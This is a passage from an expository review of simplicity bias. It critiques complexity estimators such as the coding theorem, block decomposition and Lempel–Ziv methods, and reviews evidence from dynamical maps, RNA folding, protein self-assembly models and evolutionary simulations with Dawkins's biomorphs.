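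The 500-step limit excludes some machines that halt later, including one known to halt after 47,176,870 steps, but such machines appear to be very rare. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), which extends the method to strings with more kinds of symbols, reports that over 99.9999 per cent of the machines that halted within 8,000 steps did so within 2,000.

The choice of machine is a more serious limitation. The method gives each short string a definite value because it uses one type of computer, which fixes the unknown constant by convention. Even the simplest 12-bit strings get a value above 25. *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), an early study of this approach, compared Turing machines with cellular automata, in which each cell in a row changes according to its neighbours. The two systems ranked short strings in similar orders, with some exceptions.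 This is encouraging, but both systems apply small local rules, so their agreement doesn't show that every reasonable computer would give the same ranking.

The method also risks circularity because it assumes that frequent strings are simple. It applies this assumption to machines that are not universal, where Levin's theorem doesn't guarantee it. Using the method's values to test simplicity bias in RNA would mean asking whether strings that are common among Turing machine outputs are also common among RNA structures. That question is meaningful, but Lempel–Ziv complexity provides a more independent test because it doesn't depend on the frequencies of any map.

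The coding theorem method cannot handle long strings, because an exponential increase in computing power extends its reach only linearly. The block decomposition method cuts a long string into blocks, usually of 12 bits, and adds up the tabulated complexity of each distinct block plus log2 of the number of times it occurs. A string made of 16 copies of the simplest block has an estimated complexity of about 25.6 + 4 = 29.6 bits, while the estimate for a string of 16 different blocks can exceed 570 bits.

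As a result, the number of distinct blocks affects the estimate far more than their contents do. For strings of 200 bits, Erturk and colleagues found that this number alone accounted for 99.8 per cent of the variation in the standard version of the measure. The fixed cuts can also hide repetition. If a 200-bit string repeats a 13-bit pattern, successive 12-bit blocks start at different points in the pattern, so 13 of the 16 blocks are different and the string looks complex. The Lempel–Ziv measure counts everything after the first 13 bits as a copy. A version of the block method with overlapping blocks avoids this error but takes longer to compute. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026) proposes letting blocks share pieces of program code, which would lower the complexity estimate for related blocks. Finding the best way to share code is NP-hard, meaning that no known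 algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The paper describes how the idea could be implemented but does not provide a finished tool.

### Patterns that compression misses

Supporters of these Turing machine methods object that ordinary compression doesn't measure Kolmogorov complexity. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) classes the Lempel–Ziv family as statistical compressors that researchers use to "allegedly approximate" it. *Lempel-Zip Complexity Reference* (2017) describes Lempel–Ziv complexity more neutrally, as Kolmogorov complexity restricted to programs that can only copy and insert.

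This restriction matters for some easily constructed strings. One example is 1,000 random bits followed by the same bits with every 0 and 1 swapped. A program can store the first half and compute the second, so the string's Kolmogorov complexity is little more than 1,000 bits. But the second half contains no long copies of parts of the first, so Lempel–Ziv parsing treats the whole string as roughly 2,000 random bits.

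In reply, Dingle and colleagues report that their main results also hold with other complexity measures, so simplicity bias is unlikely to be an artifact of one parsing rule. This answers the objection less well, because measures based on entropy, prediction and copying all detect repetition and would miss the swapped bits. The block decomposition method could in principle detect other patterns, but for strings of a few hundred bits it also mostly counts repeats.

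A better reply is that a missed pattern makes the complexity estimate too high, and so the predicted limit on probability too low. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) point out in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* that this can put an output far above the limit, where a plot would reveal it. Rare outputs with hidden patterns would still go unnoticed, since they lie below the limit.

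The Lempel–Ziv estimate for the first million binary digits of π is about a million bits, which is almost the largest error possible. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) explains that the estimate depends only on how often blocks of symbols occur, and the blocks in π occur about as often as they would in coin tosses. According to Mingard, a small share of other strings also get the maximum Lempel–Ziv value despite having simple constructions.

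A better compressor could include a test for π, but pseudorandom number generators pose a more general problem. These short programs stretch a small random seed of, say, 128 bits into a very long string that looks random. Cryptographers design some of them so that no fast algorithm can tell the output from true randomness. A fast and accurate complexity estimator could tell the two apart, because it would give low values to the generator's outputs and high values to nearly all random strings. If such generators are as secure as cryptographers believe, every practical estimate of complexity must fail on their outputs.

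## How well does complexity predict which outputs are common?

In the paper that introduced simplicity bias, Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on RNA and on models of daily rhythms, prices and plant growth. For each model, they predicted the slope a with their formula and fitted the offset b to the sampled probabilities.

### Rhythms, prices and plants

The circadian model describes a cell's daily rhythm with nine differential equations and 15 parameters. Dingle and colleagues multiplied each parameter's standard value by one of eight factors, chosen at random from 0.25 to 2 in steps of 0.25, which allows 8^15 inputs, about 3.5 × 10^13. They sampled a million of these, solved the equations, and used the up–down method to turn the concentration of one molecule into a 50-bit string. The formula gave a slope of 0.31, so each extra bit of complexity lowers the limit by about 19 per cent.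 They fitted b = 1.0 to the data. Most random inputs produced outputs whose probability was within a factor of 10 to 100 of the limit.

The price model is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which random shocks move a price and a pull draws it back towards its mean. The shocks are the input, and the output is the 40-bit string described earlier, which records when the price was above a threshold. The slope of 0.60 is a true prediction because the number of possible strings is known before any sampling. With b = −4.38, the limit is about 21 times its default value.

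L-systems are sets of rewriting rules that generate branching shapes and were originally used to model plants. Dingle and colleagues listed every valid system with rules of up to nine symbols and turned each resulting tree into a string by walking along its branches, writing 0 for a step up and 1 for a step down. The slope was 0.13 and b was 2.41. They set b from a single point for both L-systems and the price model, as they did for RNA.

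They report that they found the number of outputs and the maximum complexity for the circadian model and L-systems by enumerating all the inputs. That enumeration also gives the output probabilities directly, so in these two cases using the formula tests the theory but saves no work. In the price model, one would expect simple strings even without information theory, because a price that moves gradually tends to stay on one side of the threshold for several steps, which produces long runs of the same digit. The theory adds an estimate of how fast the limit on an output's probability falls as its complexity rises.

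### From order to chaos

The logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with μx(1 − x), allows a finer test because its behaviour changes from regular to chaotic as μ changes. In a 2024 study of one-dimensional systems, Dingle and colleagues chose a million starting values at random, with μ also chosen at random from a set range. They discarded the first 50 steps of each sequence and recorded whether x was at least 0.5 at each of the next 25. They used the rescaled complexity, for which the predicted slope is 1, and left b at 0, so the predicted line has no fitted constants.

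When μ is below about 3.57, the sequence settles on one value or a repeating cycle. Above that point, chaotic sequences appear, though some ranges of μ still give regular ones. At μ = 4, almost every starting value leads to chaos. The table shows how the bias changes with the range of μ. The predicted value a = 1 corresponds to a slope of −0.30 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and the third column converts the fitted slopes to values of a.

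| Range of μ | Fitted slope of log10 P(x) | Equivalent a | Mean complexity of outputs (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −0.18 | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| 3 to 4 | −0.17 | 0.56 | 10.3 |
| 3.57 to 4 | −0.04 | 0.13 | 14.1 |
| 4 only | 0.02 | −0.07 | 16.4 |

Random 25-bit strings have a mean complexity of 16.2 bits on this scale, so the outputs at μ = 4 look random.

Dingle and colleagues say that the prediction agrees "remarkably well" with the data over the full range of μ, although the fitted line is only 60 per cent as steep as the predicted one. Sampling accounts for part of this difference. The predicted limit for the most complex strings is 2^(−25), about 3 × 10^(−8), but any string that appears even once in a million samples gets an estimated probability of at least 10^(−6).

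They also concede that some preference for simple strings is unsurprising here, because more than four-fifths of the range from 0 to 4 produces only 0s or only 1s. They find the roughly exponential fall in the upper limit notable, but stress that they have not proved that it comes from algorithmic information theory.

How much such a result confirms depends on how simplicity bias is defined. Hamzi and Dingle (2024), in *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map*, accept any of three levels: a loose inverse relation between probability and complexity, an upper limit on probability that falls roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale as complexity rises, or such a line with a slope close to 1. Over the full range of μ, the logistic map clearly reaches the second level, but its fitted slope is not close enough to 1 to reach the third.

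The Gauss map and the sine map, which each have a parameter that controls their behaviour, also show the bias. Dingle and colleagues describe the Gauss map's slope as very close to the prediction, but their fitted value of −0.13 is less than half of −0.30 in magnitude if the two are on the same scale. For the sine map, the upper edge of the points curves upwards at high complexity, and they cannot explain this curve.

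The Bernoulli map, which doubles a number and drops the whole-number part, has no bias. Doubling shifts the number's binary digits one place to the left, and thresholding at 0.5 gives the first digit after the point. The output is therefore 25 successive binary digits of the starting value, and every string is equally likely. The tent map, which is equivalent to the logistic map at μ = 4 after a change of coordinates, has no strong bias either. The Bernoulli and tent maps are both extremely simple, so a map's simplicity is not enough to create a bias. The map must also discard much of the information in its random inputs.

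Adding noise can create simplicity bias, but too much noise removes it. Hamzi and Dingle added a random number between −ε and ε at every step of the logistic map. At μ = 1 without noise, the sequence tends to 0 and yields only 0s, so there are no different strings to compare. With ε = 0.375, many different strings appeared, and the simple ones were the most common. Much larger noise makes the digits nearly independent, which removes the bias. Larger errors in measuring x also weaken the bias.

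### Simple outputs that are rare

In a plot of probability against complexity, the outputs of most of these maps fill a triangle. The bound forms the sloping upper edge, and the lower left corner contains outputs that are simple but very rare. Complexity therefore puts an upper limit on an output's probability but no lower limit.

Alaskandarani and Dingle found outputs that were much rarer than their complexity would suggest in nearly every map they considered. These included L-systems, where Dingle and colleagues had checked every input, so more thorough sampling would not make such outputs disappear. Many are rare in a particular system for reasons unrelated to their complexity. In a collection of economic and social statistics, Alaskandarani and Dingle wrote 1 for years above a series' mean and 0 for the rest. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s was about a thousand times as common as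 a string of 1s with a single 0 in the middle, although both had the same estimated complexity. Any steadily growing quantity produces the first pattern, while the second requires a quantity to fall from above its mean for just one year and then recover.

They also compared strings of equal complexity by counting how often 0 changes to 1 or back. In three of the four maps they examined, strings with more changes tended to be rarer. They tentatively suggest that this pattern is widespread in nature, because change often requires energy. Compression does not capture this preference, because a regular oscillation compresses nearly as well as a single switch.

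*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) relates these rare outputs to the complexity of the inputs that produce them. Suppose a map has 2^30 inputs of 30 bits each, and some output x can be described in 8 bits. Ignoring constants, the bound allows x a probability of up to 2^(−8), which corresponds to 2^22 inputs. If only 2^12 inputs produce x, any of them can be specified by the 8-bit description of x plus 12 bits for the input's position in the list of inputs that produce x. Each of these inputs therefore has a description of about 20 bits, ten fewer than a typical input needs. The probability of x is 2^(−18), which is also ten bits, or a factor of 1,024, below the bound.

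In general, if an input p of n bits produces x, then

K(p|f,n) ≤ K(x|f,n) + log2(2^n P(x)) + O(1),

because 2^n P(x) is the number of inputs that produce x. Rearranging gives a lower limit on the probability:

P(x) ≥ 2^(−K(x|f,n) − [n − K(p|f,n)] + O(1)).

The term in square brackets is the number of bits by which p is simpler than a random input. If x lies Δ bits below the upper limit, every input that produces it must be at least about Δ bits simpler than a random one. The earlier rule that turns only the string of 100 ones into 0101…01 is an extreme case, because a string of all ones is about as simple as an input can be.

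Simple inputs are scarce, which is a second reason why outputs far below the limit have little total probability. Fewer than 2^21 programs have at most 20 bits, so fewer than 2^21 of the 2^30 inputs in the example can be ten or more bits simpler than a random input. Outputs at least ten bits below the limit can come only from these inputs, which make up less than 1 in 512 of the total. For a gap of Δ bits, the maximum share is about 2^(−Δ+1), ignoring the unknown constant.

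Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis checked the lower limit on three maps small enough to examine every input: a finite state transducer, the folding of RNA with 15 bases, and a perceptron, which is a network with a single layer of weights. A finite state transducer is a machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time and whose only memory is which of a few states it is in. They ran one with five states on all 2^30 inputs of 30 bits. A string of 15 zeros followed by 15 ones is simple, but the machine rarely produces it because five states are too few to count to 15. Adding the complexity of the inputs clearly narrowed the spread of the points for the transducer and for RNA, but less for the perceptron.

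This lower limit is of little practical use for prediction, because finding the most complex input for each output generally means examining all the inputs, which already gives the exact probabilities. The limit on the total probability of rare outputs can be calculated without examining all the inputs, and it roughly matched the data from eight maps, including the circadian, price and L-system models.

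### Guessing which of two outputs is more common

Alaskandarani and Dingle tested how well complexity alone predicts which of two outputs is more probable. They drew 10,000 pairs of outputs from each of four maps, either by sampling random inputs, which favours common outputs, or by giving every output the same chance of being chosen. They guessed that the simpler output in each pair was more probable, and guessed at random when the two complexities were equal. Random guessing alone would be right half the time.

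| Map | Correct for pairs from random inputs (%) | Correct when every output has the same chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finite state transducer | 79 | 63 |
| Natural time series | 81 | 80 |
| RNA structures | 78 | 71 |
| Random polynomial curves | 82 | 73 |

The last column overstates the method's accuracy for every map except the transducer, because Alaskandarani and Dingle had only partial samples of the others, and these miss many rare outputs. The transducer's 63 per cent is therefore the best guide to how well the method ranks two outputs picked without regard to how common they are. A coin toss is also a weak baseline. Strings with fewer changes tend to be more common, so a rule that only counted changes might do well too.

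### Forecasting without past data

In *A Note on A Priori Forecasting and Simplicity Bias in Time Series*, Dingle, Kamal and Hamzi (2022) collected about 36,000 World Bank time series on subjects such as health, education and energy. They took 15 consecutive years from each and converted them to strings in three ways: by comparing each value with the series' mean, by recording rises and falls, and by recording rises and falls after subtracting a straight-line trend. They set the constants in the predicted limit, a and b, to 1 and 0 without fitting either. The limit followed the data most closely with the first method. With the second, a cluster of strings with a complexity of about 13 bits lay above the limit. Using complexity alone, they picked the more common of two strings about 80 per cent of the time.

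Alaskandarani and Dingle call this "forecasting without training data", but it predicts how common a pattern is across a large collection, not next year's value of any particular series. The method based on the mean also requires a forecaster to know or estimate each series' average. The series did not come from feeding random inputs into a known map, so the theory applies to them only by analogy. Alaskandarani and Dingle add that rare simple patterns are a serious weakness here, since the method will rate many continuations as likely merely because they are simple.

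### Complexity as a starting guess in classification

*Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* tested whether probabilities estimated from complexity can help a learning program that has few examples. The task was to predict an RNA molecule's overall shape from its sequence of 100 bases. Dingle, Pau Batlle and Houman Owhadi generated 10,000 random sequences, which fell into 17 shape classes, and estimated each class's probability as 2^(−K̃(x)), with some smoothing. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the estimated and true probabilities was 0.74 for these sequences and 0.97 for sequences of 60 bases.

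They used these estimates as the starting guess in a Gaussian process, a statistical method that adjusts an initial guess to fit the training examples. The standard version starts from zero for every class. With small training sets, it classified about 6 per cent of the test sequences correctly, no better than picking one of the 17 classes at random. The version that started from the complexity-based estimates did better until the training set reached about 3,000 sequences.

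The gain came from favouring the common classes. When the researchers weighted every class equally in the score, the two versions performed almost equally, and neither beat random guessing even with about 9,000 training sequences. They had also built the small training sets with roughly equal numbers from each class, so that the examples did not show which classes were common. A random training set would have shown this directly. The estimates also ranked the shapes imperfectly, since the shape with the highest estimate accounted for 14 per cent of sequences, while the most common shape, at 31 per cent, had the second-highest estimate.

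The method works only when the classes have a pattern to compress. It can rank molecular shapes, but not labels such as "apple" and "orange", which have no meaningful complexity.

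## Do random genotypes produce simple phenotypes?

Genotype–phenotype maps have far more inputs than outputs, which biologists call redundancy. About 17 million RNA sequences of 12 bases fold into only 57 structures, and 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 bases fold into 11,218. Some structures have far more sequences than others. Greenbury and Ahnert (2015), in *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, report that 95 per cent of the 20-base sequences fold into 10 per cent of the structures. On average, a structure in that tenth has about 170 times as many sequences as one outside it. *A tractable genotype-phenotype map for the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* (2013) reports a similar imbalance in two simplified models of proteins.

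### Positions that do not matter

Greenbury and Ahnert explain the imbalance with a toy map whose genotypes are strings of 16 bits. The bits up to and including the first `11` determine the phenotype, and the remaining bits have no effect. A string without `11` has no valid phenotype. The phenotype `11` leaves 14 bits free, so a quarter of all genotypes produce it. The phenotype `011` leaves 13 bits free, so 2^13 = 8,192 genotypes produce it. There are 610 phenotypes that use all 16 bits, and each has only one genotype. A phenotype that uses l bits has frequency 2^(−l), because each free bit doubles the number of genotypes that produce it.

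This formula resembles the simplicity-bias bound with a slope of 1, except that it uses l, the number of positions the phenotype constrains, which is not the same as the phenotype's complexity. For example, the phenotype of 14 zeros followed by `11` is very regular, but only one genotype in 65,536 produces it.

In RNA, stems are more constrained than loops. Only six of the 16 possible combinations of two bases can form a pair, whereas a base in a loop can often change without affecting the structure. For the 12-base structure `(((...)))...`, 6^3 × 4^6 = 884,736 sequences, about 5 per cent of all 12-base sequences, have bases that can form all three pairs. Fewer sequences actually fold into this structure, since many of these are more stable in another fold. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) points out that most positions in real sequences are neither fully constrained nor fully free.

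The arrangement of the constrained positions also affects how many genotypes each phenotype has. If the constrained positions always come first, as in the toy map, a few phenotypes have huge sets of genotypes and most have tiny ones. *Distribution of phenotype sizes in sequence-to-structure genotype-phenotype maps* (2017) derives a power law for this case. If they can lie anywhere in the sequence, the set sizes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. There are many more ways to place an intermediate number of constrained positions than very few or very many, so sets of intermediate size are more common.

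Mutations can be used to check this mechanism. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) defines a genotype's robustness as the fraction of its single mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged. If phenotypes were scattered at random among the genotypes, a phenotype with frequency 1/1,024 would have a robustness of about 0.001. In the toy map, such a phenotype has ten coding bits and six free ones, so its robustness is 6/16, or 0.375. Each extra free bit adds 1/16 to the robustness and doubles the number of genotypes that produce the phenotype, so robustness rises with the logarithm of the frequency. Greenbury and Ahnert show roughly this relation in RNA, and *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports it for biomorphs, a computer model of branching figures.

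### Folding random RNA

Free positions explain why some phenotypes are common, but not why the common ones should be simple. A single long stem, for example, has a short description but constrains nearly every base. Whether simple RNA structures are the common ones is therefore an empirical question.

Dingle and colleagues drew 20,000 random sequences of 55 bases and used the Vienna package, a standard folding program, to find the structure with the lowest free energy for each. There are around 10^13 possible structures, so most of those in the sample would appear only once, and counting appearances would not give their probabilities. The researchers instead used a program that finds sequences that fold into a given structure and estimates by sampling how many others do the same.

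The slope formula depends on the maximum complexity as well as the number of structures. They estimated the maximum complexity by encoding 250 random sequences of dots and brackets and taking the highest value, which must have been about 135 bits to give their slope of a = 0.32.

With this slope and the offset b = 3.2, the bound limits the probability of a structure with an estimated complexity of 60 bits to 2^(−0.32 × 60 − 3.2), or about 1.8 × 10^(−7). For a structure with an estimated complexity of 80 bits, the limit is about 2.1 × 10^(−9). These limits differ by a factor of 2^(0.32 × 20) = 2^6.4, or about 84, though the actual probabilities may differ by a different factor. The ratio of the limits is the same for any two structures 20 bits apart, because b cancels out. Each structure is encoded as 110 bits, so a difference of 20 bits in complexity corresponds to about three more words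 in the Lempel–Ziv count.

Dingle and colleagues call the predicted limit "remarkably good" for this map, and still reasonable with b at its default of 0. Their sample contains at most two in every billion structures, and they expect it to miss many rare ones, including simple ones. These omissions matter little for a test of an upper limit, because random sampling would have found some of the complex structures that break the limit if they accounted for a noticeable share of all sequences. The test does depend on chain length, since the bias is much less clear for chains of about ten bases.

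The 0.1 per cent of structures that account for half of all sequences still number about ten billion, so a random sequence rarely folds into one of the very simplest. Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026), in *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, note that the complexity of randomly sampled RNA structures roughly follows a bell curve that peaks at an intermediate value. One reason is that many very simple and very complex strings of dots and brackets do not describe any valid fold. A random RNA genotype is generally more likely to produce a given simple structure than a given complex one, but it usually produces a structure of intermediate complexity.

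### A model of the yeast cell cycle

Johnston and colleagues looked for the same bias in a model of how a network of interacting molecules controls the cell cycle of budding yeast. The model has 60 coupled differential equations with 156 biochemical parameters, which serve as the genotype. The phenotype is the change in concentration of one important molecular complex over a full cycle, rather than a shape. The researchers drew five million random parameter sets in the same way as in the circadian model. They scaled every cycle to 50 steps, so that fast and slow versions of a curve counted as the same phenotype, and converted the curves to strings with the up–down method.

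The frequency of these strings fell roughly exponentially as their complexity rose. The curve of normal yeast was both the simplest and the most frequent of those found. Johnston and colleagues suggest that a bias towards simplicity was important in the network's evolution, but they concede that many of the sampled curves might not work in a living cell.

Two things weaken the evidence from normal yeast. The random parameters were all multiples of yeast's own values, so the sample came from the region around the normal genotype, where the normal curve is likely to be common. An oscillation must also rise and fall at least once per cycle, and if a cell needs a signal with no extra peaks, natural selection would favour the same simple curve as the bias does.

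### Protein complexes as tiles

Many proteins function only after joining with other proteins into a larger complex. These complexes are often symmetric, meaning they look the same after being rotated by a certain angle. A symmetric object repeats its parts, so it tends to have a short description.

Johnston and colleagues studied this with the polyomino model, in which square tiles stand for proteins and their edges for the surfaces where proteins bind. A 384-bit genome specifies 16 kinds of tile by giving each of their four edges a six-bit number. Edges numbered 1 stick to those numbered 2, 3 to 4, and so on, while 0 and 63 stick to nothing. Assembly starts with one copy of the first tile. At each step, the program picks a place where another tile can bind and attaches a copy there, until no more tiles fit. The finished shape, or polyomino, is the phenotype. The researchers ran each assembly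 20 times and set aside genomes whose shapes varied between runs or grew beyond a 16 × 16 grid.

For example, suppose the first tile has a 1 on its top edge, a 2 on its right edge and 0 on the other two. A second copy, turned by 90 degrees, binds to the first, a third binds to the second, and a fourth completes a 2 × 2 square. The remaining 360 bits of the genome can take any values that keep 1 and 2 off the other 15 tiles, and about 15 per cent of all possible values do. The square is common because specifying it leaves most of the genome free, as a short coding part does in the toy map, whereas a shape that needs all 16 tiles leaves much less free.

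Johnston and colleagues measured a shape's complexity by the number of interfaces, or binding edges, in the smallest set of rules they found for it. This measure is based on the inputs, whereas the RNA test estimated complexity from the finished structure alone. A shape that needs few instructions will almost automatically have many genomes, so the polyomino result is a less independent test of whether common outputs look simple. However, the researchers report that other complexity measures also work well.

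The researchers sampled 100 million genomes. The frequencies of the shapes varied over many orders of magnitude, and only shapes with few interfaces were common. They drew an illustrative upper limit on frequency with a = 0.75 and b = 0, which falls by about 40 per cent for each additional interface.

For comparison, they sorted more than 34,000 complexes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, into 120 binding patterns. They counted the interface types in each pattern in a similar way. A ring of six identical proteins and a ring of ten, for example, both need two types, one for each side of the contact. Patterns with few interface types were again the most frequent. Symmetric structures were far more common among complexes of six proteins than among all the possible ways to connect six units. The relation between frequency and complexity closely resembled the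 one for polyominoes.

### Did natural selection favour symmetry?

The rival explanation is that symmetric complexes are common because they are useful. Agrawal and colleagues mention possible advantages of designs that reuse a few components. Such designs need less information and fewer resources to make, and they may assemble reliably under a wider range of conditions. A closed ring also has no unused binding surfaces for more proteins to stick to.

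Johnston and colleagues conclude that their evidence strongly favours bias in the variation that mutations produce over an undiscovered adaptive process as "the first-order explanation" of protein symmetry. In the polyomino model, symmetric shapes dominate without selection for symmetry, both under random sampling and in evolutionary simulations that give every shape of the target size the same fitness.

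Selection may have contributed to the trend even if it isn't needed to explain it. If complexes with few interfaces are more stable, selection would also make frequency fall as complexity rises, so the direction of the trend can't distinguish selection from simplicity bias. The steepness might, because selection for simple complexes, added to the bias, should make frequencies fall faster in real proteins than in randomly sampled polyominoes. The two fall at similar rates, which counts somewhat against strong selection of this kind. But the rate in the model depends on its square tiles and binding rules, and Johnston and colleagues say that the closeness of the match is "probably due in part to chance".

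The archive also contains only the structures that biologists chose to study and managed to determine, and many of its proteins share ancestors, so its entries are not independent samples of what evolution produces. The model leaves out genomes whose tiles clump together without limit, on the grounds that such clumping usually harms an organism. Its frequencies therefore already assume selection against it, and this may affect which shapes remain.

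A more decisive test would compare protein complexes that need the same number of interfaces but differ in stability. Simplicity bias predicts that they are similarly common, whereas selection for stability predicts that the more stable ones are more common. Agrawal and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the earlier study, make the more cautious claim that simplicity bias may have contributed to the prevalence of symmetry alongside adaptive selection.

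### Cubes that build themselves

Symmetry and simplicity mostly go together in the polyomino study, which makes it hard to tell which of them determines a shape's frequency. Agrawal and colleagues separated the two in a three-dimensional version of the model, where cubes assemble into structures called polycubes. Each face of a cube has an interface type and an orientation, and two faces bind only if their types are complementary and their orientations match. They allowed five kinds of cube and 31 interface types, which gives more than 10^62 possible sets of rules.

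They sampled a billion of these rule sets at random. In 98.3 per cent of cases the structure grew without limit, varied from run to run, or both. Of the 17 million rule sets that each built the same finite structure every time, 56 per cent produced a single cube. The rest built about 200,000 different polycubes, including every possible one with two to six cubes. The researchers define a structure's probability as the fraction of these 17 million rule sets that build it.

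They measured assembly complexity, the information needed to specify a structure's assembly, by the number of kinds of cube, the number of interface types, and the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the rule set written as a string. For each structure, they took the lowest value among the rule sets found to build it. With all three measures, the upper limit on a structure's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. The same trend appeared among polycubes with exactly 20 cubes, so it did not arise just because large structures are both complex and rare.

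Part of the trend may come from the sampling. Many rule sets produce a common structure, so the sample probably includes one of the simplest of them. A rare structure may appear only once or twice in the sample, from rule sets that are more complicated than necessary, which makes its complexity look too high. For all seven polycubes with four cubes, a separate program that searches for the simplest rules gave the same complexities as the sample. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that errors are more likely for rarer structures.

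The bias toward symmetry is very strong. Only one of the roughly 10^14 polycubes with 20 cubes has all 48 symmetries of a cube, yet about one in 30 of the rule sets that build a 20-cube structure produces it. Half of these rule sets produce one of just 29 structures, all of which are symmetric.

But some symmetries save more instructions than others. Cubes can rotate during assembly but cannot turn into their mirror images. A structure that looks the same after a quarter turn can therefore reuse one kind of cube in four places, while a mirror symmetry generally allows less reuse. Structures can also reuse cubes without much symmetry. A central cube with single cubes attached to several of its faces needs only two kinds of cube, one for the centre and one for the arms, even when the arms are arranged irregularly.

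The clearest example is a pair of four-cube structures, a straight rod and a flat square. Both have the same 16 symmetries. The square needs one kind of cube and three interface types (including the neutral type that binds to nothing), while the rod needs three kinds of cube and five interface types. Of the seven polycubes with four cubes, the square is the most probable and the rod the least.

A quarter turn of the square moves each cube to the next cube's position, so a single kind can fill all four positions. In the rod, the axis of the turn runs through every cube, so the turn leaves them all in place and this symmetry doesn't reduce the number of kinds needed. A half turn about the rod's midpoint swaps its ends, so they can be the same kind. It also swaps the two middle cubes, but these must be different kinds, because two identical ones would meet at faces of the same type, and in this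 model no type binds to itself.

A rod of n cubes needs n/2 + 1 kinds of cube, with n/2 rounded down. Moving one end cube to the side makes an L-shape, which needs n − 1 kinds. Five kinds are therefore enough for rods of up to nine cubes, but for L-shapes of at most six.

Comparing rods and squares in proteins would partly separate the rival explanations. Selection for symmetry alone would favour both equally, while simplicity bias would favour the square. Selection for stability would still be hard to rule out, because the square has four contacts between its cubes and the rod has only three. The difference in complexity also depends on the binding rules. Many proteins bind to copies of themselves through identical surfaces. If the model allowed this, the two middle cubes of the rod could be the same kind, and the rod would need two kinds of cube instead of three.

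## Does the bias survive mutation and natural selection?

In a living population, each new genotype is a slightly altered copy of an old one rather than a random draw from all possible genotypes, and natural selection affects which copies spread. How often a phenotype evolves might therefore have little to do with the share of all possible genotypes that produce it. But selection can only act on phenotypes that have already appeared, so this share still matters if mutations more often produce phenotypes with a large share than those with a small one.

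### The arrival of the frequent

In *The Arrival of the Frequent* (2014), Schaper and Louis calculated how long a population takes to produce a new phenotype. They used the Wright–Fisher model, in which N individuals produce N offspring each generation and then die. Fitter individuals tend to have more offspring, and each of the L positions in an offspring's genotype mutates with a small probability μ. The population therefore produces about NLμ mutations per generation. If a fraction φ of the mutations from its current phenotype lead to phenotype p, then p appears about NLμφ times per generation, so the average wait is 1/(NLμφ) generations.

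In a map that assigns phenotypes to genotypes at random, φ is close to the phenotype frequency of p. Schaper and Louis found that this is also roughly true of RNA, though with much more scatter. Waiting times in their simulations varied over many orders of magnitude, and frequent phenotypes generally appeared first. When mutations are so rare that almost all individuals share one genotype, the wait is still inversely proportional to φ, but the formula needs a correction because extra copies of the same genotype do not help the population explore new ones.

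Now suppose that two new phenotypes are both fitter than the current one. Most new mutants die out by chance, even advantageous ones. By a standard approximation, a mutant whose fitness is 1 + s times that of the others has a chance of about 2s of taking over the population, if s is small. The more frequent phenotype (1) is therefore more likely to take over first than the fitter one (2) if

φ₁s₁ > φ₂s₂.

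This holds only if mutations are so scarce that one phenotype has usually taken over before a successful mutant of the other arises.

Nora Martin, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis simulated such a case in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*. Their population had 500 individuals with nine genes each, and each gene mutated with probability 0.0001 per generation, which gives 0.45 mutations per generation across the population. About 0.97 per cent of mutations led to the frequent phenotype and 0.019 per cent to the rare one, so the frequent phenotype appeared about every 230 generations and the rare one about every 11,700. If their fitness advantages are 2 and 10 per cent, each new mutant has roughly a 4 per cent chance of taking over for the frequent phenotype and 20 per cent for the rare one. A mutant that takes over therefore arises about every 5,700 generations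 for the frequent phenotype and every 58,000 for the rare one, so the frequent phenotype takes over first about ten times as often. Even if the rare phenotype were so fit that it took over whenever it appeared, it would do so first only about one time in three.

In a population of 500,000 the outcome reverses, and the rare but fitter phenotype overtakes the frequent one despite starting later. The frequent phenotype now appears about four times per generation and the rare one once every 12 generations. By a rough calculation, the frequent phenotype on its own would take about 350 generations to reach half the population, and the rare one fewer than 200, including the wait for a successful mutant.

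### Dawkins's biomorphs

The phenotypes in this simulation were biomorphs, branching line drawings that Richard Dawkins used in *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how selection can build complicated forms in small steps. A biomorph's genotype is a list of nine whole numbers. The first eight set the directions and lengths of the lines, and the ninth sets how many times the drawing branches.

Martin and colleagues allowed seven values for each of the first eight genes and eight for the ninth, which gives 46,118,408 genotypes. They drew every figure on a 30 × 30 pixel grid and counted figures with identical pixels as one phenotype. This left about 9.8 million phenotypes, and about nine million of them have only two genotypes each. The number of genotypes per phenotype varies by a factor of more than a million.

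Much of this bias comes from genes that have no effect. A figure with three stages of growth leaves three of the first eight genes unused, so about 2 × 7³ = 686 genotypes produce it. A figure with four stages leaves one gene unused and has about 14 genotypes, while one with five or more stages uses every gene and typically has two. The factor of two arises because all biomorphs are symmetric, so reversing the sign of every sideways direction gives the same figure. A bias towards simple figures remained when the researchers fixed the ninth gene at 8, so unused genes are not the only cause. They estimated complexity with the block decomposition method and found no figures that were both complex and common. A Lempel–Ziv measure led to the same conclusion.

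A first simulation of 2,000 individuals without selection tracked three phenotypes. On average, the most frequent appeared in about seven individuals per generation, and the second most frequent appeared once every 28 generations. The rarest appeared twice in 100,000 generations.

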